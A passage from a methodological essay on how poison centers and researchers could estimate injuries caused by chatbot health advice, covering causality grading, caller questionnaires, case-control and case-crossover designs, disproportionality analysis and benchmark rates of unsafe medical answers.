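In 2022 the reviewers placed 2,622 of 3,255 deaths, about four in five, in the first three grades. In the other fifth, they were not persuaded that the recorded poisoning was linked to the death. Reviewers of AI cases should likewise expect some injuries that followed chatbot advice without a persuasive link to it, since a growing share of all patients will have asked a chatbot something before they got hurt.

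These grades suit AI advice better than the drug-safety tools do because they don't depend on stopping or restarting an exposure. The "contributory" grade is also useful because AI advice nearly always combines with something else, such as an illness, a product in the cupboard or a fixed idea about salt. However, case files often lack the information needed to assign a grade. The team that reviewed children's deaths found that in many cases neither the reason code nor the narrative recorded the circumstances, and it urged centers to get more detail from police and child protection services. The wording of a chatbot's answer will be missing even more often.

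### Why rerunning the prompt proves little

When there is no chat log, investigators can ask the chatbot again, but its answers can vary. In the bromide case, two sensible attempts at this gave answers with quite different implications. In one, reported in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a journalist's query to ChatGPT also produced bromide, but only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting, with a note about hot tubs.

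Rerunning the patient's question may not reproduce the answer he received, partly because the company may have replaced or retrained the model since then. An AI search summary also depends on web pages, which can change within a day. Even the same model can give different answers to the same words, because chatbots normally choose among likely words partly at random. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gives a dangerous answer, since one dangerous answer in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as about 2.5%. The rerun also lacks the context of the patient's conversation. He may have spent an hour explaining his theory about chloride before he asked, and a chatbot with a memory feature could have drawn on weeks of earlier chats.

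If rerunning a patient's question produces only safe answers, the AI may still have caused the injury, because injured patients are more likely than typical users to have received a dangerous answer. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a question and 1% of them get a dangerous answer. Of those 100 people, 20 follow it and are poisoned. Of the 9,900 who get a safe answer, five poison themselves in the same way for other reasons. The dangerous answer would appear in only about one rerun in a hundred, yet 20 of the 25 poisoned patients (80%) received it.

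Rerunning a patient's prompt is still worthwhile, because it can show whether their memory of the answer is plausible. The results are much more informative if the investigator uses the exact wording and the same version of the model, and repeats the prompt many times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools a system used, and make them available to investigators. The paper covers AI systems that carry out tasks, but someone investigating a wrong search summary would need much the same records, including the pages the search engine drew on.

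The best evidence is the original conversation, which is often on the patient's phone. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, about chatbots and mental illness, suggests clinicians consider reviewing chat excerpts with patients. A toxicologist could do the same at the bedside and note the date, AI product and exact words. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* includes a standard form for incidents and near misses that hospitals could adapt. If the patient has deleted the chat, the company may still have a copy, but Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that usage data and user feedback go only to the vendor. A lawsuit can sometimes force a company to hand over a conversation, but few injuries lead to lawsuits.

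### Injuries from delay

False reassurance needs its own method, because reviewers using the drug-safety tools would dismiss almost every case. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack that it is heartburn and the person dies at home, heart disease fully explains the death. Such a strong competing explanation limits the case to "possible" at best under WHO-UMC and lowers its Naranjo score by one point. Reviewers instead have to judge what earlier care would have achieved.

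To judge whether an AI answer caused an injury by delaying care, a reviewer needs to know when the symptoms began, when the person read the answer, when they got care, and when they would have sought care without the answer. The last is a guess, but the person's question can contain clues. A woman who typed "should I call an ambulance" was probably closer to calling than one who asked what heartburn feels like.

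The reviewer then needs survival rates from patients treated early and late. If delay never helps anyone, the chance that a patient who died after a delay would have lived with earlier care is:

**(survival with earlier care − survival with late care) ÷ (1 − survival with late care)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of patients survive if care starts at once and 80% survive if it starts six hours late. Out of 100 patients who waited six hours, 20 die, and 15 of them would have lived with immediate care, but nobody can tell which 15. The chance that the delay caused a particular patient's death is therefore (0.95 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, or 75%.

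If the same patients would have waited four hours anyway, and 85% survive a four-hour delay, the chatbot's advice added only the last two hours. The chance that the advice caused a particular death falls to (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, or 25%, and the expected number of deaths due to it falls from 15 to five.

Yes-or-no verdicts would distort both counts. If reviewers attributed a death to the advice whenever that was more likely than not, they would count all 20 deaths in the first example and none in the second. Adding up the probabilities gives the right totals, 15 and five. Reviewers of delayed care should therefore record a probability for each patient, even a rough one.

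There is little evidence for such a calculation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, found far more studies of accuracy than of harm, and a lack of direct evidence on the consequences of wrong AI advice, including treatment delays. The survival rates are easier to find because doctors have studied how delay affects heart attacks, strokes and many poisonings for reasons unrelated to AI.

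### The user's own judgement

Some people will say the user caused the injury. The bromide patient was an adult who had studied nutrition. He devised the experiment, ordered the chemical and ate it for three months, and ChatGPT may have mentioned bromide only for cleaning. OpenAI responded along these lines. A spokesperson pointed to its terms, which state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on the output as a sole source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

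An injury usually has several causes, each of them necessary, but this argument depends on there being only one. If the man would not have eaten bromide without his theory about chloride, and would not have eaten it without ChatGPT's answer, both caused the poisoning under what lawyers call the "but-for" test. The same test applies when a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and the patient doesn't notice that the tablets look different. Nobody would leave the mislabeling out of a count of pharmacy errors because a more careful patient would have caught it.

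AI advice would rarely qualify as the primary cause of harm, since a chemical or a disease does the physical damage. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was one of several interacting factors in the illness, not the primary cause. A count restricted to primary causes would leave that patient out. Poison center research often works with primary causes. For example, *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* selected cases by the substance that staff thought most likely responsible for the effects.

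If an injury would not have happened without both a bad AI answer and a confusing label, correcting either would have prevented it, so it should be counted under both AI advice and labels. The two counts can then add up to more than the number of injured people, so they shouldn't be presented as shares of a single total.

The user's judgement still matters as evidence on the third and fifth questions. Someone who had already ordered the bromide and asked ChatGPT only for encouragement would probably have gone ahead anyway, so the advice fails the but-for test. It also fails if a friend had independently recommended bromide and the user would have taken the friend's advice.

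Reviewers may find it hard to keep blame out of their judgments about cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI even when both made the same decision or took the same action. Reviewers with that tendency would undercount injuries from AI advice. Written criteria for each question should help, because asking whether the man would have eaten bromide without the AI's answer is narrower than asking whose fault it was.

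### An illustrative scale

The scale below combines the poison centers' grades with the drug safety criteria that also apply to AI advice. It is an illustration that nobody has tested. Its links correspond to the last four of the five questions: the engine gave wrong advice, the person acted on it, the act or delay caused the injury, and the injury would not otherwise have happened. The first question, what the person asked, helps a reviewer decide whether the advice was wrong.

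| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Undoubtedly contributed | The original conversation contains the wrong advice, and the evidence for the other links leaves no reasonable doubt |
| Probably contributed | The evidence favors every link, but at least one leaves reasonable doubt |
| Possibly contributed | The advice came before the act, but for at least one link another explanation is about as likely |
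| Probably did not contribute | The evidence for at least one link points the other way |
| Clearly did not contribute | Reliable evidence rules out a link, for example because the person acted before asking |
| Unassessable | There is too little information to judge a link, and no prospect of more |

A case gets the grade of its weakest link. If several links are doubtful, the reviewer should go one grade lower, because all of them are less likely to hold than any one alone. If the advice was falsely reassuring, the reviewer also records the estimated chance that earlier care would have prevented the injury.

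The scale grades how sure the reviewer is, so the reviewer needs to record separately how the advice contributed to the injury. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, sorts the chatbot's role in psychosis into four types, including "catalyst" for new symptoms in a healthy person and "amplifier" for existing ones. A similar entry for medicines and chemicals could distinguish advice that supplied the idea, advice that confirmed an existing plan, and advice that delayed care.

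The bromide case could get very different grades depending on the chat log. The first row of this table uses the real evidence, and **the three logs are invented**.

| Evidence | Weakest link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Whether ChatGPT presented bromide as something to eat | Possibly contributed |
| He asks how to replace salt in food, and ChatGPT recommends sodium bromide | Whether he would have found bromide anyway | Probably contributed |
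| He asks only what can replace chloride, and ChatGPT lists bromide for cleaning | Whether the advice was wrong | Possibly contributed |
| He writes that he has been eating bromide for a month, and ChatGPT tells him to stop | All of them | Clearly did not contribute |

Even the log with the strongest evidence against ChatGPT leaves the case at "probably", because a conversation rarely shows what someone would have done without it. For the case to reach the top grade, the log would also have to include something like a message in which the man says he has never heard of bromide and will keep using ordinary salt unless ChatGPT can suggest a substitute.

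The third row depends on how reviewers define a wrong answer. Listing bromide as a cleaning chemical is correct, but Eichenberger and colleagues fault ChatGPT for not asking why they wanted to know, as they presume a medical professional would. Reviewers who think a chatbot should ask would call the answer wrong, while others would say the man misused a correct answer. Reviewers need to agree on the definition before grading, or two teams with identical files could report different numbers of injuries.

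Researchers could test the scale cheaply by collecting cases with surviving chat logs, giving some reviewers the full file and others the file without the log, and comparing the grades. If the two groups' grades differed by no more than one step in most cases, researchers could still use the many injuries without a log for a rough count. If reviewers with the log often chose "clearly did not contribute" where those without it chose "possibly", counts based on patients' memories would be too high.

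## Asking callers about AI advice and comparing groups

Reviewers can grade a case only after somebody has noticed it, which often depends on the patient mentioning a chatbot. A few poison centers or emergency departments could instead ask every patient the same questions about AI advice for several months. This would bring s, the share of recorded injuries where somebody asks about AI advice and writes down the answer, close to 1 at those sites. Researchers could then compare people who had consulted an AI answer engine with people who hadn't, which they can't do with a collection of single cases.

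### Before or after the exposure

AI advice that came before an exposure may have caused it, while advice that came afterward may have led to bad first aid, a delay or a call for help. A single "used AI" box wouldn't distinguish between these cases. The French figures have this problem because Noovo Info doesn't report how many of the Paris callers who had consulted Google or a chatbot did so before eating the doubtful food.

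The wording below is a draft that nobody has tested.

| Question | Answer options |
|---|---|
| 1. "Before this happened, had you or anyone else looked up or asked for advice about the product, medicine or food?" | Source list |
| 2. "After it happened, and before this call, did you or anyone else look up or ask for advice about what to do?" | Source list |
| 3. If either answer includes AI: "What was the advice, as exactly as you can remember? Can you still open it and read it to me?" | Do something; it's harmless or can wait; it's dangerous; call a poison center or get care; other. Also: read from the screen, or from memory |
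| 4. "What did you do after reading it?" | Followed it; followed part of it; did not follow it |
| 5. "What would you have done without that answer?" | The same thing; asked someone else; gone to hospital; waited; don't know |

The source list would have these options: nobody; a health professional; a friend or relative; the label or leaflet; a website; a chatbot; an AI summary above search results; a search engine, but the caller is unsure whether the answer came from AI; another source; caller doesn't know; caller declined; not asked. The specialist would tick every option that applies and note when the caller received any AI advice.

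Asking about all sources is better than asking only about AI, because callers can't guess which answer the interviewer is hoping for. It also allows for people who consult several sources. In *Understanding the Pathway of Cancer Information Seeking*, a cancer information service asked 6,255 users what they had consulted before contacting it. They named 3.73 sources on average, and 60.6% had used the internet. Someone worried about a swallowed tablet has less time to search than a cancer patient, but some callers will still have consulted both a chatbot and a pharmacist, and a form with room for one source would leave one of them out.

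Some cases need an answer to both questions. If a man doubles his dose on a chatbot's advice and then asks it whether he should worry, he has received AI advice twice, and only the first piece could have caused the exposure. First-aid advice can also cause a second exposure, such as when a chatbot recommends a harmful home remedy. The specialist should record the recommendation as advice taken before the second exposure.

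### Earlier surveys of callers

The closest precedent is a study of young children who got hold of tablets. *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020) examined what kind of container the tablets had been in, which standard poison center records don't show. From February to September 2017, five poison centers in Arizona, Florida and Georgia asked callers up to six extra questions. The centers' shared software identified eligible calls as they came in and chose each question based on the previous answer. If a caller couldn't take part at first, for example, because the child needed urgent care, staff tried up to three more times.

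Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 (62%) took part. Their answers to the extra questions showed that in just over half of the cases involving prescription medicines, somebody had taken the tablets out of their original packaging before the child found them. Child-resistant caps can't prevent those exposures, and the substance codes could not have shown that the tablets had been removed.

Callers from hospitals and other health care settings were less willing to take part. They made up 25.9% of the people who didn't take part and 12.7% of those who did, so about 44% of them took part, compared with 66% of other callers. This is a problem for a question about AI because the sickest patients are often already in hospital when the center hears about them. The doctor on the phone may not know what the patient read, so emergency department staff would have to ask the patient or family directly.

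Asking patients directly is feasible for routine appointments. Phreesia, which sells check-in software, surveyed patients after they checked in for a medical appointment, and 21% said they turned to chatbots for health information. If a patient is unconscious, a relative may be able to answer later.

Thal and Reinhold (2022), in *Advice for lay callers with low-risk poison exposures*, asked people who had called the Berlin poison center which medical services they had used beforehand and what they would have done if the center hadn't existed. An interviewer tried to phone 748 people, reached 438 and got full answers from 378, which is 86.3% of those reached but about half of those tried. Only 7.1% had sought other medical help before calling. They grouped internet searches with asking relatives, reading the package and doing nothing, so the published figures don't show how many callers had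 looked online first.

A cheaper method is to send a text message afterward. Starting in March 2015, Charlton, Mayo and Vakkalanka (2017) drew a random sample of 15 home cases for each day of the previous week, 105 in all, and texted the callers a five-question satisfaction survey. Random sampling would also keep staff from skipping the questions when they were busy. But at 105 people a week, it would take three and a half years to reach 19,100, even if everyone replied.

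Staff time is the main cost of asking during the call. Thal and Reinhold put the staff cost of handling and following up a call from the public at €14.79. If we assume that a call takes ten minutes of work and the AI questions add half a minute on average, the extra cost is about €0.74 a call, or some €14,000 for 19,100 calls. The added work is a bigger obstacle than the money during the evening queue in Marseille, where half a minute on each of 40 calls an hour would add 20 minutes of work to every hour. A center that busy should ask a random fraction of its callers.

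### Recall, blame and the interviewer

The Berlin interviews took place nine to twelve months after the calls, and 50 of the 438 people reached couldn't answer, some because they no longer remembered. Asking on the same day avoids most forgetting. People who have been hurt also search their memories for a reason, while people who haven't been hurt don't. If patients remember 90% of the times they asked a chatbot and a comparison group remembers 60%, AI advice will look dangerous even if it is harmless. Saved conversations help with both problems if researchers ask both groups to check them.

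The wish to avoid blame can bias callers' answers in either direction. A father who has given his son the wrong dose may readily say that a chatbot told him to, or he may be too embarrassed to admit that he asked one. Agarwal and colleagues expected a similar bias in which some parents would claim that the tablets had been in their original packaging when they hadn't. A specialist can make it easier for callers to answer honestly by giving the treatment advice first and explaining that the remaining questions won't affect it.

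Answers can also depend on the interviewer. A specialist who has just read about someone poisoned after following a chatbot's advice may press mushroom callers for details but accept a quick "no" from everyone else. Fixed wording on the screen reduces this inconsistency, and comparing the share of yes answers between specialists would reveal much of what remains. If one specialist records AI advice in 6% of calls and a colleague on the same shifts records it in 1%, the difference is probably due to how they ask.

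Centers should also test the draft questions on ordinary people. *Assessing poisoning risks related to storage of household hazardous materials* tested a poisoning questionnaire with a focus group, then restructured a nine-question sequence that included redundant items. The AI questions are most likely to fail where they ask callers to distinguish an AI summary from a website.

### How many calls

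Suppose that AI advice came before about 0.5% of exposures, and a group of centers wants to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points. The usual formula for 95% confidence is:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here p is the expected share and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.005 and d = 0.001, n is about 19,100 calls, and callers would answer yes in roughly 96 of them. Halving the margin would take four times as many calls.

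If 62% of eligible callers took part, as in Agarwal and colleagues' study, the centers would need about 30,800 eligible calls. US centers each handle about 38,000 human exposures a year on average, so one center would need about ten months and five would need about two. The Paris center, which handles 40,000 cases a year according to Noovo Info, could finish slightly sooner than the average US center.

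The margin of 0.1 points covers only chance. If the 38% who don't take part were twice as likely as participants to have followed AI advice, the true share would be 0.69% instead of 0.5%, well outside the margin. False yes answers would also inflate the count. If only 0.2% of the other callers said yes by mistake, perhaps because they confused before with after, they would add 38 false cases to the 96 real ones. Staff could check all 134 yes answers to find the false ones.

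A share of 0.5% would mean about 10,500 exposures a year nationally if the participating centers were typical. Researchers could look for injuries caused by AI among these cases, but the total would not be a count of such injuries, because most of the exposures would be minor and some would have happened anyway.

A smaller study might find no cases. Statisticians then use the **rule of three**: if none of n people is a case, the true share, p, is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule works because the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. The 0.65% limit on the share of people who drank bleach came from this rule.

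After 1,000 calls with no cases, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or more than 6,000 exposures a year in the United States. After 19,100 calls with no cases, the upper limit would be about 330 exposures a year. These limits assume that everyone who had received AI advice said so. If only half did, both limits would double.

### Why the share of AI users proves little

Suppose an emergency department finds that 34% of its poisoned patients use chatbots for health questions. That would not by itself be evidence that chatbots contribute to poisonings, because Kikuchi and colleagues found the same share among all US adults. If 80% of adults used chatbots for health, about 80% of poisoned patients would too, even if no chatbot ever gave a dangerous answer.

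The expected share also depends on who gets poisoned. In the same survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. If four-fifths of the people injured by one hazard are under 30 and the rest are over 65, we should expect about 39% of them to be chatbot users. If the proportions are reversed for another hazard, we should expect about 22%. Anyone comparing the two hazards without allowing for age would wrongly conclude that AI advice was making the first one worse.

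Researchers also need to choose the comparison survey carefully, because estimates of AI use vary. Phreesia's 21% is well below Pew's figure, and in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese found that 25% of Americans had used AI for health information. These surveys differ in date, wording and participants. If a hospital asked its patients one version of the question and compared them with people who had answered another, it could find a large difference caused entirely by the wording.

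It is more informative to ask whether the person consulted an AI answer engine about the product involved shortly before the exposure. Researchers also need to know how often similar people asked the same kind of question and came to no harm.

### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who have had the injury or mishap (the cases) and compares their past with that of similar people who haven't (the controls). It suits rare events because researchers don't have to follow a huge population and wait for injuries.

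In the invented example below, the cases are adults who called a poison center after a therapeutic error. Researchers ask them whether they consulted an AI answer engine about their medicines in the 24 hours before the error, and ask the controls the same question about the 24 hours before a comparable time.

| | Asked an AI answer engine | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 340 | 400 |
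| Controls | 64 | 736 | 800 |

Among the cases, 15% had asked, compared with 8% of the controls. The **odds ratio** compares the odds of having asked in the two groups:

**OR = (60 ÷ 340) ÷ (64 ÷ 736) ≈ 2.0**

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Because therapeutic errors are uncommon on any given day, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so people who asked had about twice the risk of an error.

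The **attributable fraction** converts this into a share of cases. If the association is entirely causal, the fraction among the people who asked is:

**(OR − 1) ÷ OR ≈ 0.51**

About 30 of the 60 errors among people who asked, or 7.6% of all 400 cases, would then be due to the advice. The calculation doesn't show which errors those were, so it can't replace grading individual cases.

It is a big assumption that the association is entirely causal. Someone who has just started a medicine is more likely to ask a chatbot about it and also more likely to take it wrongly. Researchers would have to compare chatbot users and non-users who have all just started a medicine. Otherwise, a harmless chatbot would appear to cause errors that happened because the medicine was unfamiliar.

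Timing errors can distort the result at least as much. Suppose that 20 of the 60 cases had actually asked after the error, to find out whether it was dangerous. Reclassifying them leaves 40 who asked beforehand and 360 who didn't, and the odds ratio falls to 1.3, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.9. Most of the apparent doubling of risk came from 20 people confusing the order of two events. This is why the draft has separate questions for before and after the error, and why a time read from a phone is much more useful than a remembered one.

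### Choosing the controls

Controls should be people who would have entered the study as cases if they had made the same mistake. For therapeutic errors, this means adults who take medicines and would call the poison center if something went wrong.

Few healthy members of the public agree to join a comparison group, though they seem the natural choice for one. *Risk factors for unintentional poisoning in children aged 1–3 years in NSW*, an Australian study, used three control groups: children with other injuries, sick children and healthy children. About 10% of the invited children in the poisoning group enrolled, compared with 6% of the injured and 4% of the sick. To recruit healthy children, the researchers gave letters to child care centers and playgroups to distribute, and under 1% of those letters led to an enrollment. The study was left with nine poisoned children to analyze. When so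 few people accept, those who do may differ from the rest in ways that matter, such as how often they look things up.

A better first choice of controls would be adults of similar age who also take a regular medicine but call the same center about something unrelated to their medicines, such as an insect sting. Like the cases, they know the number and are willing to use it. The same specialists can ask them the same questions, and their memories should be about as good because they too have just had a fright. Parents calling about toddlers would be easier to find, but they are mostly young adults, who use chatbots more than older patients do. Including them would raise AI use among the controls and could hide a real danger.

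A serious drawback of using callers as controls is that some people call only because an AI answer recommended it, as the French surge shows. If habitual chatbot users are overrepresented among the callers with trivial stings who serve as controls, the odds ratio will be too low. A second control group could be pharmacy customers of the same age who collect the same medicines. This group would have different weaknesses, mainly low participation, so similar odds ratios from both groups would be fairly convincing.

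The study also needs a hazard that people commonly ask about, so medicines are a more promising subject than an obscure chemical. If only 0.5% of controls had consulted an AI answer engine, 800 controls would include about four such people, too few for a useful estimate.

### Case-crossover studies

A case-crossover study needs no separate control group because it compares each patient with themselves at another time. Researchers might ask whether the patient consulted an AI answer engine in the two hours before the error and in the same two hours a week earlier. Age, education and general carefulness hardly change in a week, so they can't explain a difference in AI use between the two periods.

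Here is an invented result for 300 patients.

| | Asked in the same two hours a week earlier | Did not ask a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked just before the error** | 4 | 45 |
| **Did not ask just before the error** | 15 | 236 |

The odds ratio uses only the 60 patients whose behavior differed between the two times, so it is 45 ÷ 15, or 3.0. The other 240 patients asked both times or neither time and don't affect it. With only 60 patients, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.7 to 5.4.

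This design suits sudden events that follow soon after the advice, such as taking a wrong dose or inhaling fumes. It wouldn't have worked for the man who ate sodium bromide for three months, because there was no single dangerous moment to compare with an ordinary one. It also doesn't rule out other causes that come and go. For example, a fever on the day of the error could both prompt the patient to ask a chatbot a question and make them more likely to misread a label.

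Few people remember what they looked up a week ago, which would normally make the comparison unreliable. But many chatbots keep a dated history, so researchers can check the earlier period without relying on recall. AI search summaries are harder to check, because a browser history may show the search but not the answer that appeared above the links.

### Disproportionality in drug-reaction reports

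Drug regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug without trouble, so they use disproportionality analysis to look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. They measure this with the **reporting odds ratio**, or ROR. In this invented example, the drug is new and the reaction is liver injury.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
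| **New drug** | 30 | 970 |
| **All other drugs** | 1,000 | 99,000 |

**ROR = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 3.1**

The 95% interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.4. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least a few reports. A signal is a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean the drug triples the risk of liver injury, because the table contains only people whom somebody reported.

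For AI advice, the rows would be cases with and without such advice before the exposure, and the columns would be a particular hazard and all other hazards. A high ROR for wild mushrooms would suggest that AI answer engines give worse advice about mushrooms than about other subjects, or at least that people who eat wild mushrooms rely on them more. The ROR could not show that AI advice is dangerous overall, because if the advice increased every kind of poisoning by the same proportion, no hazard would have a high ROR.

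The method would need a shared code for AI advice, the two time points, and a record of whether anyone asked the caller about AI advice. An analyst could also compare people who consulted AI with people who consulted a website or a friend. This would help separate the effect of AI from the fact that people look up some hazards more than others.

Publicity can create a signal from nothing. Suppose that centers receive 1,000 mushroom calls and 49,000 others, and that AI advice came before 2% of each. After a newspaper story about a chatbot and a mushroom, specialists ask every mushroom caller about AI but only one in ten of the rest. They find 20 cases among the mushroom calls and 98 among the others. If the database treats everyone else as a "no", the ROR is:

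**(20 ÷ 98) ÷ (980 ÷ 48,902) ≈ 10**

That would look like an emergency, even though mushroom calls are no different from other calls. If the database instead has a "not asked" option, the analyst can leave out the 44,100 callers who weren't asked. That leaves 4,802 actual "no" answers among the other calls, and the ROR falls to exactly 1, which removes the false signal.

It would not fix every effect of publicity, because people who read the story are also more likely to call about mushrooms and to mention a chatbot when they do. Many such reports can also hide other problems, because the analysis compares each hazard's share of AI cases with its share of other cases. Analysts can rerun the calculation using only cases from before the story, but this leaves them with fewer cases.

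### Injuries that AI advice prevented

Counting only injuries would give an unfair picture of AI answer engines, because they also direct people to help. Rutgers Health describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman in New Jersey who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. It advised her to call the Poison Help line. Within minutes she was talking to specialists at the New Jersey Poison Control Center, who considered the medicine, the stage of her pregnancy and other details before deciding on next steps.

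The draft form would record her case as AI advice after the exposure, with a referral that she followed. It would be wrong to count it as a prevented injury, because Rutgers Health doesn't report whether the medicine could have harmed her or the pregnancy, or what she would have done without the referral. In the Berlin survey, 87.6% of callers said they would have turned to a doctor, hospital or ambulance if there had been no poison center. Many people referred by a chatbot would presumably have found help elsewhere too.

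To estimate a net effect, reviewers would have to judge how much the advice changed each person's chance of injury, then add up those changes. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened | People | Change in the chance of a moderate or worse outcome | Expected change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an unsafe instruction | 40 | +30 percentage points | +12 |
| Called late after false reassurance | 25 | +20 percentage points | +5 |
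| Called promptly after a referral | 200 | −4 percentage points | −8 |
| **Net effect** | | | **+9** |

The result depends heavily on question 5, about what people would have done otherwise. If half of the 200 referred callers would have called just as promptly anyway, the referrals prevented four injuries instead of eight, and the net effect rises to 13. Callers will often guess at this answer, so researchers should publish the range of results.

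Referrals also affect costs. Thal and Reinhold estimate that a low-risk case costs the German health system €41.99 on average with the poison center and €145.92 without it. On those figures, AI referrals for low-risk cases save money if at least 29% of the people referred would otherwise have behaved like the Berlin callers, who mostly said they would have sought medical care. This assumes that the others would have used no medical care, so their calls only add costs. The calculation leaves out the harm to seriously poisoned patients who have to wait to get through, so the true break-even share is higher when the lines are full.

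Centers could find some further benefits by also asking these questions of people who call only for information. Someone who read in an AI summary that two cleaning products were dangerous together, and called to check before using them, may have avoided an injury. Most successes will never reach a center, because a person who gets good advice and follows it has no reason to call. A case-control study can detect these successes indirectly. If asking AI prevents more errors than it causes, a smaller share of cases than controls will have asked, and the odds ratio will be below 1. The attributable fraction is also a net figure, so the excess of 30 errors in the therapeutic error example could mean that the advice caused 40 and prevented 10.

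People who don't go to a doctor are harder to classify. Raynes and Maese report that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a health care provider after using AI. Some didn't need the visit and others delayed care they needed, but neither group appears in the records of the provider they didn't visit.

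## How often answers are dangerous and how often people follow them

People who stay at home on a chatbot's advice may never appear in a medical record. An estimate that starts from the answers can include them, because it multiplies the first four terms of the chain instead of working backwards from recorded cases:

**Expected injuries = questions (Q) × dangerous answers (e) × acted on (a) × injured (h)**

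Researchers have published many estimates of how often answers are dangerous (e), since they can test a chatbot without involving patients. They know less about how often people follow those answers (a) and almost nothing about the harm that results (h).

### Severe errors in doctors' questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOHARM, one of the most thorough tests of medical advice from AI. The mid-2026 version has 100 cases based on messages that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Physicians altered the details to protect patients' identities, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields. For each case, the specialists also chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

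For the grading, eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and a physician merged similar ones, leaving 4,249 in total. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated how appropriate each action was, from 1 to 9. A severe error means recommending an action that all three rated 1, or leaving out one that all three rated 9. Gemini models compared each answer with the rated list and agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other.

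In the main results, which cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering, each system made an error that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. One case involved a woman who had had a dangerous reaction to a cancer drug and wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised holding off on the next dose and involving her cancer specialist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with precautions.

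Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Severely wrong recommendations were therefore much rarer, probably affecting fewer than one case in 20 even for the worst system. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models also scored worse for harm by omission than for harm by bad recommendations, though one of the six, Claude Opus, did the scoring.

An omission matters less to an injury count than a bad recommendation, because it often leaves the patient no worse off than if they hadn't asked. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any system they tested. The grading was also strict, and the grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. But an omission can cause harm through false reassurance. If an answer leaves out "go to hospital",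 someone who would otherwise have gone may stay home.

A NOHARM case is very different from a layperson's question because a doctor has already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a prepared case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the diagnosis doctors finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A chatbot that doesn't ask questions misses most of that history. But the NOHARM cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to want help, while many laypeople's questions are easy. We can't tell from NOHARM whether e is higher or lower for the public, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their results as rates of real clinical harm.

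### Medicines, first aid and emergencies

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions much closer to what people type, such as "How do you fix numbness?" Physicians judged whether acting on each answer could harm a patient. The share judged unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so the study can't show how often another would have disagreed. The researchers chose questions that asked for advice because these carry the most risk, so the rate across all health questions is probably lower.

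The share of answers counted as unsafe depends heavily on how "unsafe" is defined. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes and classed 28 (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. It rated only six of those (2% of all the answers) as major.

Tests on medicines suggest that errors are concentrated among the patients most vulnerable to them. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* used data from real elderly patients, and its quality scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot. Quality was lower and potential harm greater for patients with weaker kidneys and longer lists of medicines. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test in Thai, all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines, supplements and identifying drugs.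 Parents ask poison centers about these subjects, but the test had only four questions on each.

In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, Kular and Kumar (2025) asked two versions of ChatGPT 13 questions about resuscitating children and treating choking. Only three of the 52 answers fully matched the American Heart Association's guidelines. Another 31 were merely superficial, and some of their gaps would make little difference to a parent, such as not mentioning a hospital bed's resuscitation setting. Ten (19%) contradicted the guidelines, including one that would have had a bystander check for a pulse before starting resuscitation, which wastes time when a child isn't breathing.

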